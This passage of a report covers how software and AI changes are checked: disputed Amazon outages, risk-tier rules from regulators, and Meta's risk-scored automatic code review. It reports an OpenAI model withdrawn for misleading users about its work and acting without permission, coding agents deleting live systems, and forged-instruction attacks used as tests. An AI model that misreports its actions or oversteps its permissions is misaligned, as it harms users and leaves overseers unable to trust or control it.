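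Amazon rejects that account in a public statement, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

The two versions overlap more than they seem to, because a change can be "AI-assisted" even when a person writes every line after reading a model's advice. The versions still differ on how many incidents AI contributed to, and outsiders can't settle that without Amazon's records. The outages are therefore not an established case of AI-written code getting past its checks.

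Amazon's response is also disputed. Roytburg, citing CNBC, describes a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening. Amazon says it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That would be consistent with stricter handling of all critical changes, whether or not they involved AI.

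Accounts also differ on the cause of an earlier 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder relays a report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon told GeekWire that the cause was a misconfigured role, which gave the wrong access permissions, and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete a system only if its permissions allow it.

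Some well-known incidents involve no failed check. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, working for the engineer Alexey Grigorev, erased a live website and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had let it handle the changes from start to finish. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. A permission limit or an approval step might have prevented the loss, but the case isn't evidence that tests or reviews fail, because the agent acted directly on the live system.

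### A release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of the internal alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want.

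The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried out tasks without permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely. The company decided to focus on making later models safer.

A trial with users would have been a poor way to find either fault, because people tend to like an agent that reports success and doesn't interrupt them with questions, at least until they discover what it did. A test can compare the agent's report with a log of its actions, which most users never read.

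OpenAI had promised this kind of gate after the GPT-4o update, when it said that deception could block a launch. The promise may not have caused the later decision, since much else had changed in 17 months, including a summer of reports about misbehaving agents. Still, the company dropped a model that was better at the tasks its customers pay for, which is fairly strong evidence that the gate could block a launch in practice.

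Nobody can say what the model would have done in use, so the harm the decision prevented is unknown. Passing the checks also does not prove that a model will be harmless in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month for a model the company did release, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

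A failure rate needs the number of failures and the number of releases, and published incidents give neither. The number of incidents that reach the public is roughly

releases × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose two companies each release 100 versions. One company has four failed releases and reports all four publicly. The other has 20 and reports two. Going by published incidents, the second company looks twice as safe, although its releases fail five times as often.

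Companies rarely explain a failure that nobody outside has noticed. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, and it did so after weeks of complaints. It also wanted to deny that it had lowered Claude's quality to save computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gates at other companies may stop releases every week without outsiders hearing about it.

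The kinds of fault in the published cases are also unrepresentative. A chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people soon becomes news, whereas a fault that is slow to appear, rare or pleasing to users may never produce a complaint. A team that learns only from published incidents will therefore underestimate these quieter faults, which staged release also tends to miss.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions five major updates to the model in about a year, which can serve as a rough denominator for a failure rate. One withdrawal in five would give a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 72% for the share of updates with a serious fault, assuming the other four had none that went unnoticed.

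Incident databases inherit these problems and can add errors. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states as fact that poor review of AI-generated code caused the outages. It also lists Amazon's cloud services among the systems affected, though Amazon says they were not involved. An AI model generated the summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A tally of such entries would still include this one as a confirmed failure of AI-written code.

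Even a company's own diagnosis of an incident can be wrong. Stokel-Walker reports that in the survey for the debugging company Undo, 93% of engineering leaders said an AI hallucination had led somebody to misidentify the cause of a problem. Early explanations of an outage also often change as engineers learn more.

Incident reports are more useful as a source of test cases. The shop could write 20 messages in which customers confidently misstate the returns policy, send them to its assistant and see how often it agrees. The test would take an afternoon, and the shop would learn more from it about its assistant's tendency to flatter customers than from any count of other companies' failures.

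## How official rules scale checks to risk

Testing the assistant for flattery takes an afternoon, so the shop can't do it for every reworded greeting and has to decide which changes deserve that much work. Regulators of medical devices, banks, aircraft and public services have written rules for similar decisions. Many of these rules sort software into risk tiers, each with its own level of checking.

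Risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it would do. A fault that costs the shop $10 in one conversation in 100 loses 10 cents per conversation on average, and so does a fault that costs $1,000 in one in 10,000. The shop can measure the common fault with a few hundred cases, but it would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the rare one occurs no more than once in 10,000. Severity is usually easier to judge beforehand than likelihood, and the official rules rely on it more. Meta's statistical scores instead predict which changes are likely to cause trouble.

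### Rating each feature in a medical device factory

Makers of medical devices in the US have to validate the software they use in production and quality management. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends working through four questions to decide how thorough the validation should be. The burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk". The guidance covers AI tools used to make a device, such as a vision model that inspects syringes, but not the software in the device itself.

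1. What is each feature for? A factory might use one spreadsheet to write down oven temperatures and also to calculate from them whether a curing process is under control. Writing down readings may need no tests beyond the vendor's own, but the custom formula might.
2. What happens if the feature fails? It poses a *high process risk* if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The manufacturer has to consider failures that are foreseeable even if they are unlikely, such as a power cut.
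3. Which tests suit that risk? For *scripted* tests, somebody writes the cases down beforehand. In *unscripted* tests, the tester explores the program or guesses where it will break. The FDA suggests scripted tests, or a mixture, for high-risk features and unscripted tests for the rest, but lets manufacturers choose differently.
4. What should the record contain? It should give the intended use, the risk rating, the tests, any problems, a conclusion, and who tested the feature and when. A scripted test also needs a result for every case, whereas a summary is enough for an unscripted one.

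Features of the same program can therefore get very different checks. One of the FDA's examples is a program that tracks products with defects. If the feature that opens a case doesn't work properly, other procedures still keep the defective products separate, so the manufacturer tests it without a script. Another feature prompts the user to decide whether products that have left the factory need a correction or a recall. If that prompt never appears, unsafe devices could stay in use, so the manufacturer writes a detailed test protocol, repeats the tests in various scenarios and has somebody with authority sign the record. For the help menu of another program, the manufacturer only needs to assess the vendor and install the software properly.

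A human check can lower the risk rating. In another example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person inspects the materials before use, a mix-up should not reach the patient, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the software also inspects the materials, the risk is rated high. The lower rating is justified only if the inspector catches wrong materials. Experiments on over-reliance give some reason to test this with a deliberate mix-up.

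Manufacturers do the rating themselves. The guidance is not binding, although the duty to validate is.

### Rating a bank's models by what depends on them

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. It covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

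Each bank rates the *materiality* of its own models by their exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how much depends on a model's output, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A model that predicts loan defaults is therefore more material when used to price $20 billion of mortgages than when used to decide who receives a brochure. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions.

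The bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A more material model calls for fuller validation, in which validators examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. Validation normally starts before the bank first uses the model. If an urgent need prevents that, the bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

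The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Organizations usually keep an inventory of all their models, with enough information to understand the risks of each one and of the whole collection. Several models that share a faulty assumption can fail together even if each looks minor by itself.

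SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly, so it covers a bank's fraud score but not an assistant built on a language model. The exclusion is defensible because the guidance depends heavily on comparing estimates with later outcomes, and a reply to a customer often has no such outcome. But it leaves banks to work out from their general risk policies how to check the components whose outputs are hardest to judge. The OCC's notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the OCC and the other two regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

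The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Software levels in aircraft

DO-178C, a standard for software in aircraft, has five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have. At each level, developers have to meet a certain number of *objectives* and produce documents showing that they did. Some objectives require *independence*, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems, which like Ansys sells tools for this work, gives these counts:

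| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Work increases most between levels D and C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. Level A has only two more objectives than level B but requires a separate verifier for twelve more, so the main change at the top of the scale is who does the checking. The experiment in which a fresh verifier caught more seeded faults than the builder's own tests did gives some support for requiring separate verifiers.

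A safety assessment of the wider system sets the level before the DO-178C work begins. This takes the decision at least partly away from the team that would have to do the extra work, an advantage over the FDA's arrangement. In *AC 20-115D*, the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the US rules and tells developers who use it to satisfy every objective for their level. Lower levels also require fewer documents, since not all of the specified documents apply to every level, according to an earlier FAA circular.

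### The European and Canadian rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, largely according to where people use them. It prohibits some practices and imposes its main duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in a field the Act lists. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services among these fields.

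For a high-risk system, Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The Act gives no minimum figure, so the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, must decide what level is appropriate.

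These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed fields and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by the time of the update.

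Providers rate much of the risk themselves. If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, it can avoid the high-risk duties even if the system works in a listed field. It must still document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Canada rates federal agencies' automated decisions by their effects on people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 edition, describes four levels:

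| Level | Typical effect | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person decides | Head of the department |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board |

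To find the level, a department answers the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It does this at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must also publish the result. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### Three uses of the refund assistant

The Canadian directive doesn't apply to a private shop, but its levels are easy to adopt. Suppose the shop considers three uses for its assistant: drafting replies that employees send, paying refunds of up to $50 on its own, and closing the accounts of customers who seem to be committing fraud.

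The shop still has to rate the drafts, although an employee sends them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an official. A wrong draft is easy to correct, so Level I seems right. Wrongly refusing a small refund might leave a customer without the money for some weeks, which suggests Level II. Losing an account fits Level III because the customer may also lose store credit and the proof of purchase for a warranty, and the shop may be unable to restore them.

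| | Drafting replies (I) | Paying small refunds (II) | Closing accounts (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | The existing 200 messages | About 900 messages, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 87% | The same 900, plus 300 honest customers whose accounts look suspicious |
| Review | An employee reads every draft | An outside expert reviews the system before launch, and the support manager reads a weekly sample | An outside expert reviews the system, and an employee decides every case |
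| Record | Versions, scores, and who tested them | Also the expert's findings and the reason for each payment or refusal | Also the evidence in each case, the employee's name and the director's approval |

The directive requires the outside expert, the employee's decision and the director's approval, but it doesn't set the sizes of the evaluation sets. Those are calculated the same way as for any gate. Even if the assistant recommends closing none of the 300 honest customers' accounts, its true error rate on such accounts could be as high as 1%.

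The third rating changes the product as well as the tests, because at Level III the assistant may only recommend closing an account. Canada's higher rating requires a person to make the decision, whereas in the FDA's restocking example a person's check makes the lower rating possible. Under the AI Act, the shop would probably have no high-risk duties for any of the three uses, because selling earbuds is not a listed field.

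Rating each decision separately can also obscure the total loss. If the assistant pays 300 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 5% are wrong, the shop loses $600 a day, or about $219,000 a year. The bank regulators' idea of exposure accounts for this total better than reversibility does. The shop could keep Level II for a single refund and add a daily limit on total refunds, which ordinary code can enforce and a unit test can check.

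### Six risks and a test for each

None of these rules specifies which tests a language model needs. Zhou proposes a framework for regulated software that matches tests to six kinds of risk. The examples here come from the refund shop.

| Risk | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | The assistant says the return period is 60 days | Questions with reference answers from experts |
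| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | It explains how to open a swollen battery | Requests that it should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | It reveals another customer's address | Invented personal details in the test records, and attempts to extract them |
| Bias and unfairness | It is curt with customers who have foreign names | Pairs of messages that differ only in the name |
| Instability under change | A new model version starts approving late returns | A fixed regression set |
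| Adversarial use and misuse | It obeys a forged note from management | Deliberate attacks, with the successful ones kept as regression tests |

Zhou recommends starting with the highest risks. A feature that influences medical work would get extensive tests, while one that only rephrases documentation could begin with lighter tests and monitoring. The framework also has tiers of testing for changes. Moving to another model provider or giving the assistant a new function might require the full regression set and deliberate attacks, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the set.

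That last suggestion is risky, because the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. In the tests by Muse and colleagues, one prompt change damaged more slices than either model change did, though the prompt change may not have been minor. For a small edit, the shop could safely skip the deliberate attacks but should still run the whole regression set, which takes little effort once it exists.

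The framework is a proposal with one case study, a help assistant in clinical research software, which provides examples of failures but no results. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations and that it sets no thresholds, so two teams could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same release.

### Where the effort goes

Supporters of tiers argue that uniform checking wastes effort on trivial functions. Suppose the shop's engineers have 100 hours a month to review 200 changes, 20 of which affect payments. If they divide the time equally, each change gets 30 minutes. If they spend two hours on each payment change, four times as long, they still have 20 minutes for each of the other 180.

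Tiering works only if the ratings are right, because a change rated too low gets less review time than it would under uniform review. If the team wrongly puts 5 of the 20 payment changes in the low tier, each gets only 20 minutes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns that the risks of automated decisions are difficult to anticipate fully during development. In 2025, Anthropic's routine change to server traffic spread an existing bug to far more of Claude's users, though a sensible rater would probably have put the change in a low risk tier. Regularly updating the ratings helps when a system's use grows, but it wouldn't have caught this change, which did its damage within two days.

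The other objection is that the people doing the rating also pay for the checks. Device makers, banks, AI providers and Canadian departments all rate their own systems. Canadian departments also select their own outside reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Self-rating is practical because the producer knows the software best and no regulator could rate every spreadsheet in every factory. But a producer who expects a lower rating to save months of work has an incentive to find reasons for it, perhaps without any dishonesty.

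Small details of a scheme can strengthen that incentive. Canada's questionnaire has a maximum risk score of 169 points. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for its safeguards, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with 90 points would then drop from 53% to 45% of the maximum, which moves it from Level III to Level II, where software may make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. On a question about risk, an unknown therefore counts as low risk, although the department should know more by the second assessment.

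The weights also affect the level, because only 60 of the 169 points concern the decision and its impact. A system with all 60 and no others would score 36%, which is Level II, even if its decisions were irreversible. A real system like this would almost certainly gain points for its data and design, but a total can still dilute the most important answer. DO-178C avoids this by basing the software level only on the worst effect of a failure.

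In Europe, the dispute is partly about systems being rated too risky. The July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes this as a way to prevent overclassification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought time. That criticism is compatible with keeping the tiers and lightening the duties in the top one. Heavy duties also make a low rating more attractive, so a regulator who wants honest ratings has a reason to keep the top tier's duties manageable.

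### Whether raters agree

A risk tier means little if it depends on who does the rating, and one of the FDA's examples shows how close the decision can be. A manufacturer uses a program to analyse trends in product quality. The manufacturer rates the program's database connections as high risk because bad data could hide a quality problem. It rates the analysis and reporting functions as not high risk because nobody intends to base quality decisions on them. But an error in the analysis could hide the same problem, so a second rater might easily put both in the high tier.

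Canada has a guide for departments that should improve the "consistency and quality" of their answers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. This suggests that officials see inconsistent answers as a problem, but it doesn't show how common they are.

The shop could measure agreement by having two engineers rate the same 50 changes separately. Suppose each puts 10 in the high tier and they agree on 42 of the 50. That is 84%, which sounds good, but most changes are clearly minor. Two people who assigned the same numbers of ratings at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

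(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The engineers' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Of the 10 changes that one engineer rated high, the other rated 4 low. The shop could put every change they disagree on in the high tier, which would then hold 14 changes instead of 10.

### Whether tiers improve results

Making a rule official doesn't show that its requirements work. A low accident rate in an industry that scales checks to risk wouldn't show this either, because other safeguards could also keep the rate low. In aviation, these include trained pilots, backup systems and accident investigations. Comparing failure rates between risk tiers is no better, since the riskiest software gets the most checking.

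The shop can test its tiers by giving a random sample of low-tier changes the full high-tier review. If reviewers find no serious fault in 300 of them, probably fewer than 1% of low-tier changes have a serious fault that such a review would catch. If they find several, some low-tier changes belong in a higher tier, and the shop can look at what those changes have in common. At an extra 100 minutes each, the 300 reviews would take 500 hours, so a small team would have to spread them over a few years or do fewer and accept a less precise estimate.

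## Meta's records on scaling checks by predicted risk

Meta's papers appear to be the largest published record of scaling checks to predicted risk. Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, many of them written by AI. A model scores how likely each change is to cause an incident, and some low-scoring changes now go in without human review. With this many changes, Meta can learn whether its risk tiers work without waiting the years a small shop would need. The scoring model is itself a learned component and has the usual weaknesses of one.

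### From code freezes to a risk score

Meta used to freeze its code during busy periods such as the holiday shopping season. This reduced outages but delayed a lot of harmless work. The company later asked experts to list the most sensitive parts of the code and held back only changes to those. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested this policy on past data in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. It would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A statistical model that held back the same share of changes would have caught 61%.

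In the winter of 2023, Meta used such a model to hold back 16% of changes. About a third of those were merged after the author gave a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, engineers merged 42% more changes and had 52% fewer incidents. The result is encouraging, but it compares only two winters, and other things at Meta may have changed between them.

The model is called the Diff Risk Score, because Meta calls a code change a diff. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, compared several ways of building it:

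1. After each incident, experts at Meta work out what triggered it. If it was a code change, that change gets the label 1. All other changes get 0.
2. The training data covered 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. With so few examples of trouble, the researchers resampled the data until one change in six was a harmful one.
3. A language model read the title of each change, the author's test plan and the code, and learned to predict the label. The probability it gave to a 1 became the score.
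4. The researchers ranked 181,052 later changes by score and counted how many of the 305 incidents came from those at the top.

| Model | Incidents caught by flagging the riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned on incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
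| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The logistic regression uses about a dozen measurements of a change, such as how many files it touches and whether any of them has been involved in an incident before, but not the code itself. It outperformed one language model, and it outperformed the other two until the researchers fine-tuned them. The best model was smaller than the next-best model but had also been trained on Meta's past code changes. All of these models are old now, and the risk score has since moved to a larger model.

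### What a flag tells a reviewer

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, illustrate the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. About two changes in a thousand at Meta cause an outage, so 100,000 changes would include 200 harmful ones. The model would flag 10,000 changes, of which 120 are harmful, and leave 90,000 unflagged, of which 80 are harmful. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident:

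(120 / 10,000) / (80 / 90,000) = 1.2% / 0.089% = 13.5

Yet 40% of the incidents would still come from changes that nobody flagged. And 9,880 of the 10,000 flagged changes would be harmless.

The best model in the 2024 test did worse than this illustration. It caught 42.3% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, so a flagged change was about 6.6 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

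The score is more useful for identifying low-risk changes. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so a threshold of P20 admits only the safest 20% of changes. In the 2024 test, the half of changes ranked safest caused 11.5% of the incidents.

### How RADAR approves a change

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta built it because the number of changes per developer rose by 51% over a year while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Coding agents were responsible for more than 80% of the increase.

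An automated change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR sorts it by source. Some changes come from fixed rewriting rules, such as one that replaces an old function call everywhere. Others come from a language model that rewrites code, or from a coding agent that follows a standard prompt, which Meta calls a runbook.
2. Some code is off limits, including open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews.
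3. A runbook needs a good record. Over the past 60 days it must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes.
4. The change has to score below a threshold. In the parts of Meta that the paper describes in most detail, this is the safest 50% for runbooks on an approved list and the safest 20% for other AI sources.
5. A language model reads the change and looks for safe signals, such as the removal of unused code, and risk signals, such as a possible security hole. It approves only if it finds no risk signal and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
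6. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.
7. The approved change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it.

Changes made by fixed rewriting rules can skip the score and the model's review, because engineers approve each rule once instead of checking every change it makes. Changes by human authors face a stricter default threshold, the safest 5%. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Changes that pass a further set of checks can skip that later review.

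Each part of Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that the risk score has practically no effect on them, and it relies on the model reviewer instead. That looks like a weak substitute, because the best model reviewer in the Django experiment accepted 45% of wrong patches. Meta's reviewer does, however, handle simpler changes and have stricter instructions.

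### Half a million changes

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the May 2026 paper. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Adams and colleagues also report relaxing a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They conclude that the switch did not reduce safety, but the revert and incident rates they cite are for all 535,290 changes together. Comparing the rates before and after the switch would have tested this directly.

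The paper also says the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Perhaps changes with human review took 4.3 times as long, which would be a fall of 77%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Simple changes probably move faster under any system, so RADAR may not account for all of that difference.

### Safe changes were already safe

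RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to human reviewers, so its changes would have a lower incident rate even if its own review added nothing. The one-fiftieth figure therefore does not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do.

In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused 11.5% of incidents and the other half caused 88.5%, so their incident rates differed by a factor of 7.7 before RADAR reviewed anything. Sorting alone could therefore explain a difference of roughly that size. The remaining factor of six or seven could come from RADAR's other filters, which exclude sensitive code, drop runbooks with a bad record and favour tasks like deleting unused code. It could also come from the model reviewer catching faults. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

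Meta trained the score to predict incidents, and RADAR's changes look much better on incidents than on reverts. Choosing changes by predicted incidents would produce that pattern, but so would a model reviewer that catches mainly serious faults. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence for the selection explanation.

Mockus and colleagues had the same problem in reverse. In their data, changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, as were changes to code with more test coverage, probably because engineers had given the riskiest changes the most scrutiny. Meta could not use a model that seemed to give developers a reason to drop their reviewers, so the team looked for other predictors. Concluding that RADAR prevents incidents calls for as much caution as concluding that reviewers cause them.

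The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. The paper gives its rates per reviewed change, but RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. Some of the others may never have merged, so they couldn't have caused an incident. If none of them merged, the incident rate per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, or about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50.

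Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say their safety comparison is not a causal estimate, that changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR, and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted over time. Engineers can also blame the wrong change for an incident when several merge close together.

In the one direct check of what human review might have added, domain experts examined every incident among the RADAR changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the footnote reporting this is badly worded. It is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. A better check would mix the changes that caused incidents with harmless ones, give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and count how many they stop.

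The record is still good evidence for a narrower claim, that skipping human review on these changes led to few incidents at Meta. The paper gives no incident count, but if other changes cause two incidents per thousand, a fiftieth of that rate is about 21 incidents in 535,290 changes. Human review could have prevented at most those 21, regardless of how RADAR chose the changes. At five minutes per review, reviewing the changes that RADAR merged would have taken about 27,600 hours, or at least 1,300 hours for each incident prevented, and most teams would have a better use for that time.

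### A trial with random assignment

Meta could find out what human review adds by sending a random share of eligible changes to people:

1. RADAR runs all its checks on a change but does not merge it yet.
2. If the change passes, a random number decides whether it merges automatically or goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer doesn't learn that RADAR has approved it, since that might make them less careful.
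3. Meta follows both groups for, say, three months and counts incidents, reverts and later repairs. The experts who trace the causes of incidents don't know which group a change was in.
4. The analysis keeps every change in its original group, including any that the reviewer rejected. Otherwise the human group would lose its worst changes from the count.

Because the two groups would contain the same kinds of change, any difference larger than chance would come from the review.

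Incidents are so rare among these changes, at 4 per 100,000, that the trial would need nearly 1.2 million changes in each group to show that human review halves the rate, and people would have to review one of those groups. Measuring reverts is more practical. If engineers revert 0.5% of automatically approved changes and human review would halve that, about 9,400 changes per group would be enough. At its busiest, RADAR approves that many in less than a day.

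Meta might also learn from its existing data by comparing runbook changes just below and just above the risk threshold for automatic merging. A change at the 49th percentile of risk can merge automatically, while one at the 51st goes to a person, though the two are about equally risky. Comparing many such changes that pass all the other checks would remove most of the selection problem. It would also test the changes most affected by where the threshold is set.

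In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. They assigned an extra reviewer to about half of the changes. Authors who tried to merge without resolving the warning also had to give a reason. Reviewers left 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and the time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%.

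The paper does not report whether incidents fell. The trial was probably large enough to detect a halving, since each group would have had about 70 incidents at the rate in the 2024 test. Paraspatki and colleagues list the connection to longer-term outcomes as future work. So far, the trial shows that extra review makes people more careful, but not that it prevents outages.

### Harm the score doesn't predict

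The Diff Risk Score predicts recorded incidents, which at Meta include failures of a product's core functions and serious problems with privacy, security or billing. A change that makes a page slightly slower, or makes the code harder to maintain, may never lead to a recorded incident. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers can also fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident.

The score also doesn't measure the size of the harm, because its training labels are only 0 or 1. An outage that annoys a thousand people gets the same label as one that exposes their private messages. Official risk tiers rely mainly on severity, so a team could sensibly use both, sorting changes by score only within the limits that a severity tier allows.

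The risk models may also be less accurate on new kinds of change. A model trained on the incidents of 2022 and 2023 had few examples of code written by today's agents, and that code may fail in different ways. Abreu and colleagues warn that performance may degrade over time and that the models may need periodic retraining. A percentile threshold can hide this drift because it ranks changes against each other. If every change became twice as risky, the safest half would still fall under the threshold, and RADAR would approve about as many changes as before.

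Using the score also leaves later versions with fewer incidents to learn from. When the score stops a dangerous change and the author rewrites it, the incident that would have become an example never occurs.

Authors also respond to the score. In the randomised trial, the extra review raised by 9.56% the share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold. Some of these changes probably became safer. But the review tool also recommends longer test plans and smaller changes, and an author who splits one large change into five may get five low scores for the same code.

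Meta reports that configuration changes are another large source of incidents besides code changes, and it is building separate models for them. A refund shop would have a similar gap, because a score trained on code changes would be a poor measure of the risk of a new sentence in the assistant's prompt.

### Explaining a score

A developer who sees only a high risk score doesn't know what to fix. The developer can at least trace the logistic regression's score to a measurement, such as an earlier incident in the same file, but a language model's score comes without reasons.

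In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to show developers where to look in a code change. For each hunk, a block of neighbouring changed lines, they added up the model's *attention weights*, the numbers that control how strongly each piece of the input feeds into the model's answer. They then highlighted the two hunks with the highest totals.

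To test this, experts marked the lines that had caused real outages. The two highlighted hunks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of the changes, and a developer had to read 26% of the changed lines on average. One hunk alone included such a line in 30.76% of the changes.

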